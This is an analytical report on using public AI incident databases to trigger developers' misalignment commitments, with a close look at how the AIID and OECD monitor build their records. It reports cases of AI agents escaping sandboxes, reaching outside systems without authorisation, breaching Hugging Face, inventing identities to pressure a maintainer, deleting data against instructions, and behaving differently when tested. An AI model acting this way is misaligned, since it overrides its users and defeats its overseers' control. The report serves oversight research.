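# Public AI Incident Databases as Inputs to Developers' Misalignment Triggers

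## What misalignment triggers and public incident databases are

AI incident databases are public collections of records about events in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it. Non-profit groups, researchers and an intergovernmental organisation run the best-known ones, and most of the material comes from the news. Their founders wanted engineers and policymakers to learn from past failures. The records could also provide evidence of misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its users or makers did not intend. Some AI developers promise, or face calls to promise, that they will take a particular step, such as withdrawing a model or cutting back what it may do unsupervised, if evidence appears that a model in use is misaligned. Whether public records can supply that evidence depends on what the promise requires and which incidents the databases accept.

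### If-then commitments and misalignment triggers

Such a promise is a kind of if-then commitment. In the standard form given by Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has a dangerous capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. For example, suppose a model can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The ability to give this advice is the "tripwire". Developers look for it with tests that are mostly easier than the real task, so that they have early warning.

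Developers mostly use conditions of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of developers' safety frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that policies across companies require developers to tighten security and restrict deployment as a model nears a capability threshold. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomous AI development, according to the overview *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), and all deal with misuse more than with misalignment.

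A misalignment trigger is a stated condition that obliges a developer to take a predetermined action when there is evidence that a model acts against its users' or developer's intentions. For example, a developer might commit to the following: "If we find good evidence that our coding agent deleted a customer's data after the customer told it not to, we will within three days remove its ability to delete anything, in every product, until we have found the cause." The standard form, such as the weapons tripwire, is instead based on what a model could do if someone asked. A developer can test for a capability in the laboratory whenever it chooses, but misconduct may appear only in ordinary use. Laboratory tests for misconduct are also less trustworthy, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) puts this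 problem first among the limits of laboratory work on the subject. Evidence from deployment, including public records, therefore matters more for misalignment triggers than for the weapons tripwire.

Published frameworks contain some rules similar to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that makes deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty benchmark. This threshold applies to a model's conduct in a test, so nothing a customer sees after release can trigger it. The developer also reserves the right to release a model when the expected benefits outweigh the risk a benchmark has identified, which leaves it with little obligation to meet the threshold.

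*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a system "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The post claims that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, and concludes that companies should pause. This is a true misalignment trigger, though a very loose one. Almost any odd transcript could satisfy "what looks like", and the commitment sets no end point for the pause, since the post acknowledges that nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate.

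### Misalignment-type events and their neighbours

A tighter trigger must define which events count. A misalignment-type event is one in which an AI system itself acted against instructions or evident intent. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) pay its bills, and a manager has told the agent to pay nothing above €5,000 without her approval. If the agent splits a €12,000 bill into three payments to stay under the limit, that is a misalignment-type event. If a clerk tells the agent to draw up false invoices and it complies, that is misuse by the clerk. If the agent misreads €1,500 as €4,500 and pays the larger sum, that is a plain error. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice to send the money to a different account, and the agent obeys, that is manipulation by an outsider, using a technique security researchers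 call prompt injection.

Manipulation is hard to separate from misalignment because the agent does act against its owner's wishes. The distinction is useful in practice because the instruction came from an attacker, so the developer must look first at how the agent handles untrusted text, and less at what it does when left alone. Error is also hard to separate, because an outsider who sees only the bank statement cannot tell whether the agent split the payments because it thought the limit applied to each transfer.

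*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of agent-related events and labelled separately who acted and how the event came to light. The agent acted in 380 of them. Only 92 records were safety failures that no adversary had set off, and because that label depends on the absence of an attacker, it can cover both simple errors and disobedience. The coders marked who acted as debatable in 113 records.

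Some misalignment-type events also involve concealment. If the paying agent also reports that the manager approved the €12,000, it is hiding what it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use "scheming" only for this combination, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and "scheming-related" for misalignment or covertness on its own. A trigger doesn't have to require concealment, and one that does would exclude an agent that breaks a rule openly.

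### Four families of public record

The oldest type of database is the edited archive, in which people read reports and decide what to enter. The AI Incident Database (AIID) launched publicly in November 2020. Partnership on AI's announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, said that AI practitioners had no widely used central place to learn about past failures. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation chartered for the purpose, now runs the archive, and its editors modelled it partly on the public list of software vulnerabilities that security teams use. It held 1,460 incidents by April 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which covers controversies as well as incidents, is older. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI,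 Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. It began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, and has since become an open resource independent of government and industry.

Automated news monitors use software to do most of the reading. The main one is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which entered its first phase in 2023 and is run by the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic cooperation. When the OECD launched the beta version, it said the system scanned 150,000 news sources and collected more than a million stories a day. It said AIM was meant to provide real-time evidence for policy and regulation, and to lay the groundwork for a common framework in which countries could report incidents. AIM is far larger than the AIID, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards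 in the same April 2026 count. Its size doesn't make it complete, because the cases in the media and in academic publications are probably a small subset of all incidents, according to OECD's *AI Incidents*.

A classifier built on an archive labels records that others have collected. Simon Mylius built one for the AIID, and AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* introduced it in April 2025 as a proof of concept. It became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs to make incident data more useful for policy. A language model reads the reports behind about 1,600 AIID incidents and classifies them by risk, cause and severity of harm. The cause labels include whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the outcome was intentional, which is the closest a general archive comes to labelling misalignment. The tracker finds no incidents of its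 own, so it has the same gaps as the AIID. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the labels.

Trackers of agent behaviour are the newest family of databases, and the only one designed around what the AI system did. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches the social network X for transcripts in which users show an AI system misbehaving. Its first published data cover October 2025 to March 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built it to serve research, policy and emergency response. They considered news-based databases too slow for an emergency and too skewed towards novel, emotive and deadly incidents. Kumar and colleagues published the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026 to help people who design security tests for agents find documented failures that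 their tests don't cover.

### Harm as the condition of entry

The general databases admit events because of harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event or circumstance, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

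- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident, and hazards include near misses. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the post that presented the definitions to the public, has a section headed "AI incidents start with harm".

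*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by AIID editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" with an AI system implicated. Near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards, therefore count as incidents in the AIID. The paper's example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors put harm that has yet to occur or be detected in a separate class, "issues", which they plan to align with the OECD's hazards. Because harm need only be "alleged", they can include an event before anyone has proved it.

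None of these definitions mentions disobedience. If the €12,000 bill was genuine and the supplier got the right sum, nobody lost anything, so there was no OECD incident. An editor could still call it a hazard, because an agent that evades payment limits might plausibly cause a loss next time, but that classification would rest on the possible loss, with the broken instruction serving only as evidence for it. The case for a hazard is even weaker when an agent opens a folder it was told to leave alone and does nothing with the contents. People who later use the data can exclude more events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to study what companies disclose, discards AIM events that report a hazard or no harm if no edited archive covers them.

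A misalignment trigger may need to include events that cause no harm. When an agent evades a limit on small payments, its developer gets a warning while the stakes are low, and would lose that warning under a rule that requires harm. Still, outsiders can often confirm a loss or an injury, and requiring one keeps trivial oddities from setting off burdensome obligations.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls, even if no harm follows (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Observatory does not consider harm at all when deciding which incidents to include, and scores the evidence for misalignment and covertness.

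### What a developer could use public records for

A developer might learn from a public record that its own model had done something its monitoring missed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of a problem are often scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build products on a model, so no single party sees them all. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The analysis covered production incidents in general, so it is weak evidence about disobedient models in particular, but it does show that automated detection misses many incidents. In a more relevant case from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions. The case surfaced first on X, and Shaffer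 Shane and colleagues credit the resulting attention with forcing an update to the agent.

Events at other companies are the second thing developers can learn from, and the founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) had this use in mind. The database lists industrial product developers among its current users and invites them to look up how deployed systems have gone wrong. A developer whose agent has the same permissions as a rival's could treat the rival's incident as a reason to run its own test, and a trigger could require it to do so. Developers can't learn about rivals' incidents from private monitoring, because each company's logs cover only its own models. They can learn something from public records, but according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), these mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into types. A developer may therefore learn what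 to test for but not why the other model failed.

Public records could also let outsiders check whether a developer kept its commitments. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that if incident reports stay inside the company, nobody else can analyse them or hold the developer to account. Watchdogs already attempt such checks on capability triggers. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contends that OpenAI's rating of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, in February 2026, should have set off misalignment safeguards under the company's own framework. OpenAI had announced that rating itself, whereas a misalignment trigger depends on an event that perhaps only a customer and the developer know about. An outsider needs a dated record of that event, outside the developer's control, to show that the developer's duty to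 act had begun.

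## What a trigger needs from an incident record

A developer can apply a misalignment trigger only if the evidence shows whether each of its conditions is met. Under the example rule for a coding agent, the developer must act within three days if there is good evidence of a forbidden deletion. To apply this rule, someone has to know which model ran the agent, what the customer wrote, what the agent did, and when. The right response also depends on facts the rule leaves out, such as whether an outsider tricked the agent and whether there were five such deletions that year or five thousand.

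### The facts of a single event

The record must identify the model, because the duty falls on its developer and the remedy applies to a particular version. A product name is often too vague, since a company can run one assistant on several models and replace a model without renaming the product. Even a developer may need time to work out which model acted. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first attributed the breach to a combination of its models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named an internal research model as the main driver. A duty to withdraw "the model responsible" would have affected customers under the first account, but might have had effects only within the company under the second.

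An incident record should also state the model's settings. In cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 17 unsanctioned actions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis of that summer's incidents by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse. A developer could fairly reply that its customers never use the model in that configuration.

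The record also needs both the instruction the model received and the action it took, because neither makes sense without the other. One OpenAI model was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, so that it could post publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The instruction was clear and the hour of work makes a slip unlikely, so this is strong evidence of misalignment even without any harm.

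Other cases look worse at first but become less clear once the instructions are known. Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The people who set up the tests are therefore partly at fault, but not entirely, because in one run Claude reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that the environment was staged. The Institute for Security and Technology asks for the wording of the prompts in such cases because it would help to separate a model's conduct from badly specified limits. A record that only paraphrases the prompts may omit the detail needed to make that distinction.

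The record must also show whether a person steered the model. That person may have been an attacker, or a user who asked for role-play, goaded the agent over many messages, or built a test to provoke the behaviour. A screenshot that starts halfway through a conversation can't rule out any of these. SB 53 makes an exception for deception during a test designed to elicit it, as does a 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic. Nobody can apply that exception without knowing how the exchange began.

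To identify concealment, a developer has to compare what the agent did with what it told people it had done. If an agent claims to have run tests that it skipped, the developer needs both the claim and the log of the agent's commands. Any reasoning the model wrote down would help the developer tell a lie from a mistake. Concealment also makes the developer's other evidence less reliable. People probably notice most of the breaches when an agent breaks a rule openly, but an agent that hides them may have committed many more than anyone has noticed.

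"Good evidence" could mean a user's recollection, a screenshot, a full transcript, logs from the affected system or an admission by the developer. Some of these are much easier to fake or misread than others, so the record should state which kind exists and where another person can examine it. A trigger can then require stronger evidence for more burdensome remedies.

A trigger's time limit could start from at least three dates, each with a drawback: when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it, and when it became public. The earliest of the three Claude incidents happened in April, and Anthropic identified it in July, so a three-day limit starting from the event would have expired long before anyone knew of the incident. If the limit started from discovery, a developer could postpone its duty by looking for incidents less often. Outsiders can verify the date of publication,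 but by then the developer may have known about the incident for months.

The last fact a trigger needs about a single event is its severity, both actual and potential. During one of the Claude incidents, a malicious software package was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection to the test. Its potential severity depends on what the package could have done and how many people might have installed it if it had stayed available for a day or a week. In the most serious case from the UK tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, but a record that lists the harm as "none" would hide that only one person's attentiveness prevented it. To judge potential severity, a developer needs to know what access the agent had, whether anyone could have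 undone its actions and what stopped it.

### One grave event or a rising count

A trigger can respond to one grave event or to a rising number of lesser ones, and each kind needs different information from an incident record. For a single event, the record must have the facts right, because one mistake, such as failing to notice that an attacker caused the behavior, removes the reason for acting. The number of uses matters much less, because an agent's attempt to disable its own monitoring gives the developer cause to act however many other sessions passed without incident.

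A count can survive some mistakes. If a fifth of the records are wrong every month, the trend will still be roughly right. The danger is a change in something other than the model's behaviour. The expected number of records in a period, *n*, is

*n* = *N* × *p* × *d*

where *N* is the number of uses in which the event could have happened, *p* is the chance of the event in each use, and *d* is the share of events that reach the record. A trigger is meant to respond to *p*, but a public database shows only *n*. Suppose an agent handles 2 million relevant sessions in January and 10 million in June, and the database gains 12 records in January and 30 in June. The count has risen by 150%, while the recorded rate has fallen from 6 per million sessions to 3. The agent seems to have improved, unless people have also become half as likely to report what it does, in which case nothing has changed.

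The denominator, *N*, should include only uses in which the event was possible. For the deletion rule, those are sessions in which the agent could delete data and the customer had told it not to. If a developer divided by all its chatbot conversations, the rate would be misleadingly low.

Small counts also rise by chance. If a model causes four recorded events in an average month, and the events are independent, there is about a 5% chance of eight or more in any month. A rule that acts when the count reaches double the average would go off at least once in nearly half of all years, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Counting over a longer period reduces this problem but delays the response.

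The warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) combines conditions on how widespread incidents are with conditions that a single incident could meet. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 lists widespread incidents alongside features that a single case could have: three or more warning signs at once, strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The scale doesn't give numbers for "multiple" or "widespread", or a denominator for calculating incident rates.

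When the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scale in August 2026, it placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. Yet it found three warning signs together in the case of the invented identities: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. That case belongs at Level 4 if any one item on the Level 4 list is enough, but not if all of them are necessary, since no harm resulted. This ambiguity is tolerable for analysts, who can explain their judgement. It would be a serious flaw in a binding commitment, because the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the less demanding reading.

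### Outside incidents in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* most clearly allows for the use of public evidence. The company wrote it before the Hugging Face breach to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI may detect a potential safety incident through "notification from regulators or the press", user feedback, or reviews of activity on or off its platform. That wording is broad enough to include a public database or a post on X, though it mentions neither.

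Once OpenAI has identified a potential incident, staff assess whether it qualifies, rate its severity and alert the right teams. They then investigate its cause, scope and impact, and mitigate it "if necessary". This process commits the company to examining a press report but doesn't specify a remedy in advance, so it falls short of a misalignment trigger.

Outside events can affect decisions under the OpenAI framework in two other ways. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and may consider, among other factors, "other incidents affecting the industry". A rival's failure could therefore lead OpenAI to change its rules, though perhaps not for months. A serious incident can also lead OpenAI to update its report on a model's risks. However, the framework's tiers for loss of control (the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) depend on what the model can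 do. A model reaches the second tier partly by being able to reliably evade detection, whether or not it has done so in use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its older voluntary policy, also concentrates on categories of dangerous capability. A "High" capability rating requires misalignment safeguards, which address misconduct. The dispute over these safeguards continued after the breach, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented them for GPT-5.6.

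In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" this policy. The same statement contains a rule much closer to a misalignment trigger. If internal monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The condition, deadline and action are all set in advance. The rule covers only what the company's own monitors detect during training, evaluation and some other internal use, so a customer's complaint or a newspaper story would not start the 30-minute deadline.

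Later statements from OpenAI mostly return to capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, the company's leaders propose shared standards under which developers would show they have adequate safeguards when a model is about to cross a set capability limit. InfoCom also relays that the news site TechCrunch linked OpenAI's pause in training to a series of incidents, while Anthropic said its own six-week delay was not prompted by any incident. Companies can clearly slow down without a written trigger, but outsiders then have only the company's word for the reason and cannot predict what the next incident will lead to.

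Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) has no clause that makes public or outside incidents an input. An incident at another company could enter through two general provisions, but neither obliges Anthropic to look for one. The first requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers tests of its models and, "as appropriate", other evidence it considered. The second requires it to revisit some earlier decisions to deploy models internally in light of noteworthy new information. The policy also requires extra analysis between reports when Anthropic has a new model that is significantly more capable or risky, but it does not list an incident as a reason for that analysis.

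The policy includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by people or models. This would help detect misalignment inside the company, where Anthropic expects the greatest near-term danger of sabotage, but the logs would not record what happens to customers. Anthropic describes its response to safety incidents in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's law.

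Google DeepMind may update a released model's mitigations and its safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, if "post-market monitoring" makes this necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The company makes that decision. Its treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful precedent for a milder trigger. When the model reached an early alert threshold for cyber capability, the company tested more often and brought forward its mitigations. An incident report too weak to justify withdrawing a model could lead to similar steps.

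Developers may also hear about one another's incidents privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an information-sharing agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A private report could reach a developer sooner than a database entry would, but outsiders couldn't use it to check whether a commitment had come into force.

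### Incidents under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI affects what developers do after an incident as well as what they test before release. OpenAI's governance framework is its public summary of how it meets the Code's safety and security commitments. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the basis for accepting those risks.

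This suits a single grave event better than a rising number of small ones. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will not think an update necessary then if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a model caused more and more small incidents with the same capabilities, the six-monthly check would not by itself lead to a new report. Someone would have to decide that the incidents together had undermined the original case.

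Other developers can work from a template by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It has headings for post-market monitoring, readiness to respond to serious incidents, and events that should prompt a developer to reassess the framework itself. A misalignment trigger would fit naturally under the last heading, where a developer could list the kinds of outside report that oblige it to reconsider its rules.

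### The developer's own logs

Monitoring ordinary use can reveal problems that tests miss, because a model may recognise a test and because nobody can write a test for every task that customers will invent. Ordinary use supplies millions of real tasks, including long ones in which an agent has time to go wrong. A developer can run a classifier that costs little to run over stored sessions, then pass the suspicious ones to a stronger model and finally to a person. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of sessions searched gives a rate that the developer can compare across model versions. The easiest place to start is with the company's own staff, whose sessions raise fewer privacy problems than customers' do.

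OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Monitoring on this scale is feasible but takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much as running the models it monitors.

A developer with such a system may reasonably ask why it should consult a public database. Its logs can contain the exact model version, the full instructions, and every command with its time, while a news report may have none of these. The logs also show the total number of runs, which the developer needs to calculate how often an incident occurs. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside systems without authorisation, or about one in 23,500. These were tests, so the figure doesn't show how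 often this happens in ordinary use, but Anthropic could not have calculated it from press reports.

This argument is strong where complete logs exist and someone reads them, but neither is certain. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted it had never monitored the escaped model. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Anthropic had records of its incidents but did not notice the earliest one for about three months.

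Some evidence never reaches the developer's logs. Those logs may record that an agent issued a command, but not that a small firm lost its accounts as a result. If a customer runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own computers, the developer may have no logs at all. Where logs exist, the developer decides what to look for in them and what to publish.

The developer's logs are usually better evidence of what a model did than a public report, but the report can give the developer a reason to search them. Even an incomplete report may be useful for this if it identifies the product, the date and the behaviour well enough for the developer to find the session.

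### Checklist for an incident record

| Need | What the record should show | For one grave event | For a rising count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Developer, exact version, tools, permissions and active safeguards | Decides who must act and what to restrict | Allows comparison between versions |
| Instructions | The wording of the user's and operator's instructions, with earlier messages | Shows whether the model broke a rule | Keeps the definition of an event consistent |
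| Action | The steps the model took, in order | Must be exact | A consistent category may be enough |
| Human steering | Any attacker, provocation, role-play or test designed to elicit the behaviour | Can overturn the whole case | Must be coded in the same way throughout |
| Concealment | What the model did beside what it reported doing | May justify a stronger response and a wider search | Warns that the count may be too low |
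| Evidence | Whether there is an account, screenshot, transcript, log or admission, and who can examine it | Must be strong enough for the remedy | Some errors are tolerable if their rate is steady |
| Dates | When the event happened, when the developer learned of it and when it became public | Starts the time limit for action | Places each event in the right period |
| Severity | Actual harm, possible harm and what prevented worse | Decides whether one event is enough | Allows serious events to count for more |
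| Number of uses | Uses in which the event could have happened, over the same period | Helps to estimate the risk of recurrence, but action need not wait for it | Essential for turning a count into a rate |

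## How the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor make their records

Both the AIID and AIM can record an event while leaving most of that checklist blank. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent started deleting messages without her approval, and Yue wrote on X that she had to run to her computer to stop it. An editor wrote the AIID's entry for this event, and language models wrote AIM's.

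### How Yue's emails became Incident 1542

An AIID record starts with a report, which anyone can submit through an online form. Editors also search for reports. Submitters enter the report's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and the number of any existing record of the same event. In Yue's case, the report was an article in Business Insider.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) ranks the sources on which editors should build a record. Public primary documents, such as court filings or company disclosures, come first, followed by independent journalism with clear sourcing. Editors should use a first-hand social media post only when no other direct evidence exists. Following this ranking doesn't always improve the evidence. The record about Yue cites a news article, but the article retold her own account, so the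 record still depends on one person's word.

The editor then asks five questions:

- Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The test for the third question is whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the main cause.

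The fourth question matters most for misalignment, because an event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot behaving dangerously. The event is a near miss if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Yue intervened from outside the system, as the worker did. If a permission check built into OpenClaw had blocked the deletions, the agent would still have disobeyed her, but the event probably would not have counted as a near miss. Editors also normally leave out errors that stay inside a test or a private draft. A developer who searches the AIID for agents that tried to break rules will therefore mostly find those that got past their safeguards.

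Misconduct during a test can qualify as an incident once it affects the outside world. In Incident 1604, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. In Incident 1613, Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites while Anthropic was evaluating it.

Editors of the AI Incident Database file a report as an "issue" if it describes a danger but no qualifying event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that such reports had piled up in the review queue during the database's first two years.

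### Merging reports and filling in the fields

Before creating a record, the editor searches the AI Incident Database for the people, systems and places involved. If the event already has a record, the editor files the new report under the same incident ID, along with any later lawsuit, regulator's notice or apology. Incident 1542 has one report and Incident 1604 has twelve, so the number of incident IDs is a much better guide to the number of events than the number of articles.

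The number of IDs is still not an exact count of incidents. If the same system causes similar harm in a similar way on another occasion, the editor can list the new event as a "variant" of the first instead of giving it its own ID. A hundred more OpenClaw users could therefore lose their emails without adding a hundred IDs to the database. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of people even if it rarely makes a mistake, so editors need some way to group such cases. The count can also be too high, because the guide allows one ID for a coordinated campaign and another for a notable event within it.

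The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and fills in four main fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed or nearly harmed, and which systems were involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists Peter Steinberger among the alleged developers and Yue as both a deployer and a harmed party. It also lists "OpenClaw users" and "Email account holders" as harmed parties. Editors add these broad classes to help people find similar incidents, but someone who took them literally would think the agent had harmed many people.

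The systems field contains "OpenClaw" and "AI agent systems". OpenClaw is the agent software, and the entry doesn't identify the language model that was making its decisions. If a misalignment trigger applied to that model's developer, nobody could tell from this record which company had to act.

According to the description, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working on it. If so, the first deletions may have been a plain error. But the agent reportedly carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop, which losing the earlier instruction wouldn't explain. A developer would need the transcript to determine the cause.

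### Cautious wording and later changes

In the title of Incident 1542, the agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" Yue's emails. The AIID uses words such as "reportedly", "allegedly" and "purportedly" because it records public allegations, and its editors don't independently rule on whether each one is true. Under the guide, editors should keep the cautious word while a fact depends on a source's claim. They can state an event directly if a company admits it or a court or regulator makes a formal finding. After a settlement without an admission, they should still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

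In principle, the wording shows how firmly the facts are established, but editors don't apply the rule consistently enough for a trigger to rely on it. OpenAI publicly attributed the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 21 July 2026, and the editor created the AI Incident Database's record, *Incident 1604*, the next day. Its title still describes the models as "Reportedly" compromising Hugging Face's systems. A trigger that ignored every incident with "reportedly" in its title would miss this one, even though the developer had acknowledged it.

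Records also change after publication. Editors add reports that contain new facts and correct the fields when they learn which developer or system was involved. They rewrite the description only if the new information changes the essential event, the harm or AI's role. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. Anyone who uses a record to show that a developer's duty had begun should save a dated copy, because the entry may have changed by the time the dispute is settled.

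### The AIID's size and editors

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident IDs in May, June and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. By mid-November, the newest entries on the AI Incident Database's home page had IDs as high as 1828. The highest ID slightly overstates the total number of incidents, because editors retire an ID when they find that two records cover the same event.

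Much of this work seems to fall to one person. Daniel Atherton has signed every one of the AI Incident Database's regular roundups since April 2024, and he is the only editor credited on Incidents 1542 and 1604. His choice of what to research can change the counts. While looking at manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he decided to search back through the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. Only 11 are in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, where most misalignment-type events would be. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. If the number of agent incidents doubled, a developer would have to ask whether the agents had changed or an editor had researched them more.

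### How AIM turns news into records

AIM depends on Event Registry, a service that monitors world news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day. (When the OECD launched AIM, it gave 150,000 as the number of sources.) Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition". About 1,000 events a day have an AI tag, and AIM processes them in four steps:

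1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The same models classify each article from its text. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the other fields. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system selects by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
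4. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new record.

The system runs every day on events that are one to four days old. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to end up as a separate event.

It is unclear how many records this produces. The methodology page gives an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD's own list grew from 14,530 entries in April 2026 to about 18,100 in early October, or roughly 20 a day. Some of this growth could come from changes to old records, because the OECD introduced the present method in November 2024 and is still relabelling records from an earlier system. A graph of AIM incidents that spans November 2024 may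 partly show the change of method.

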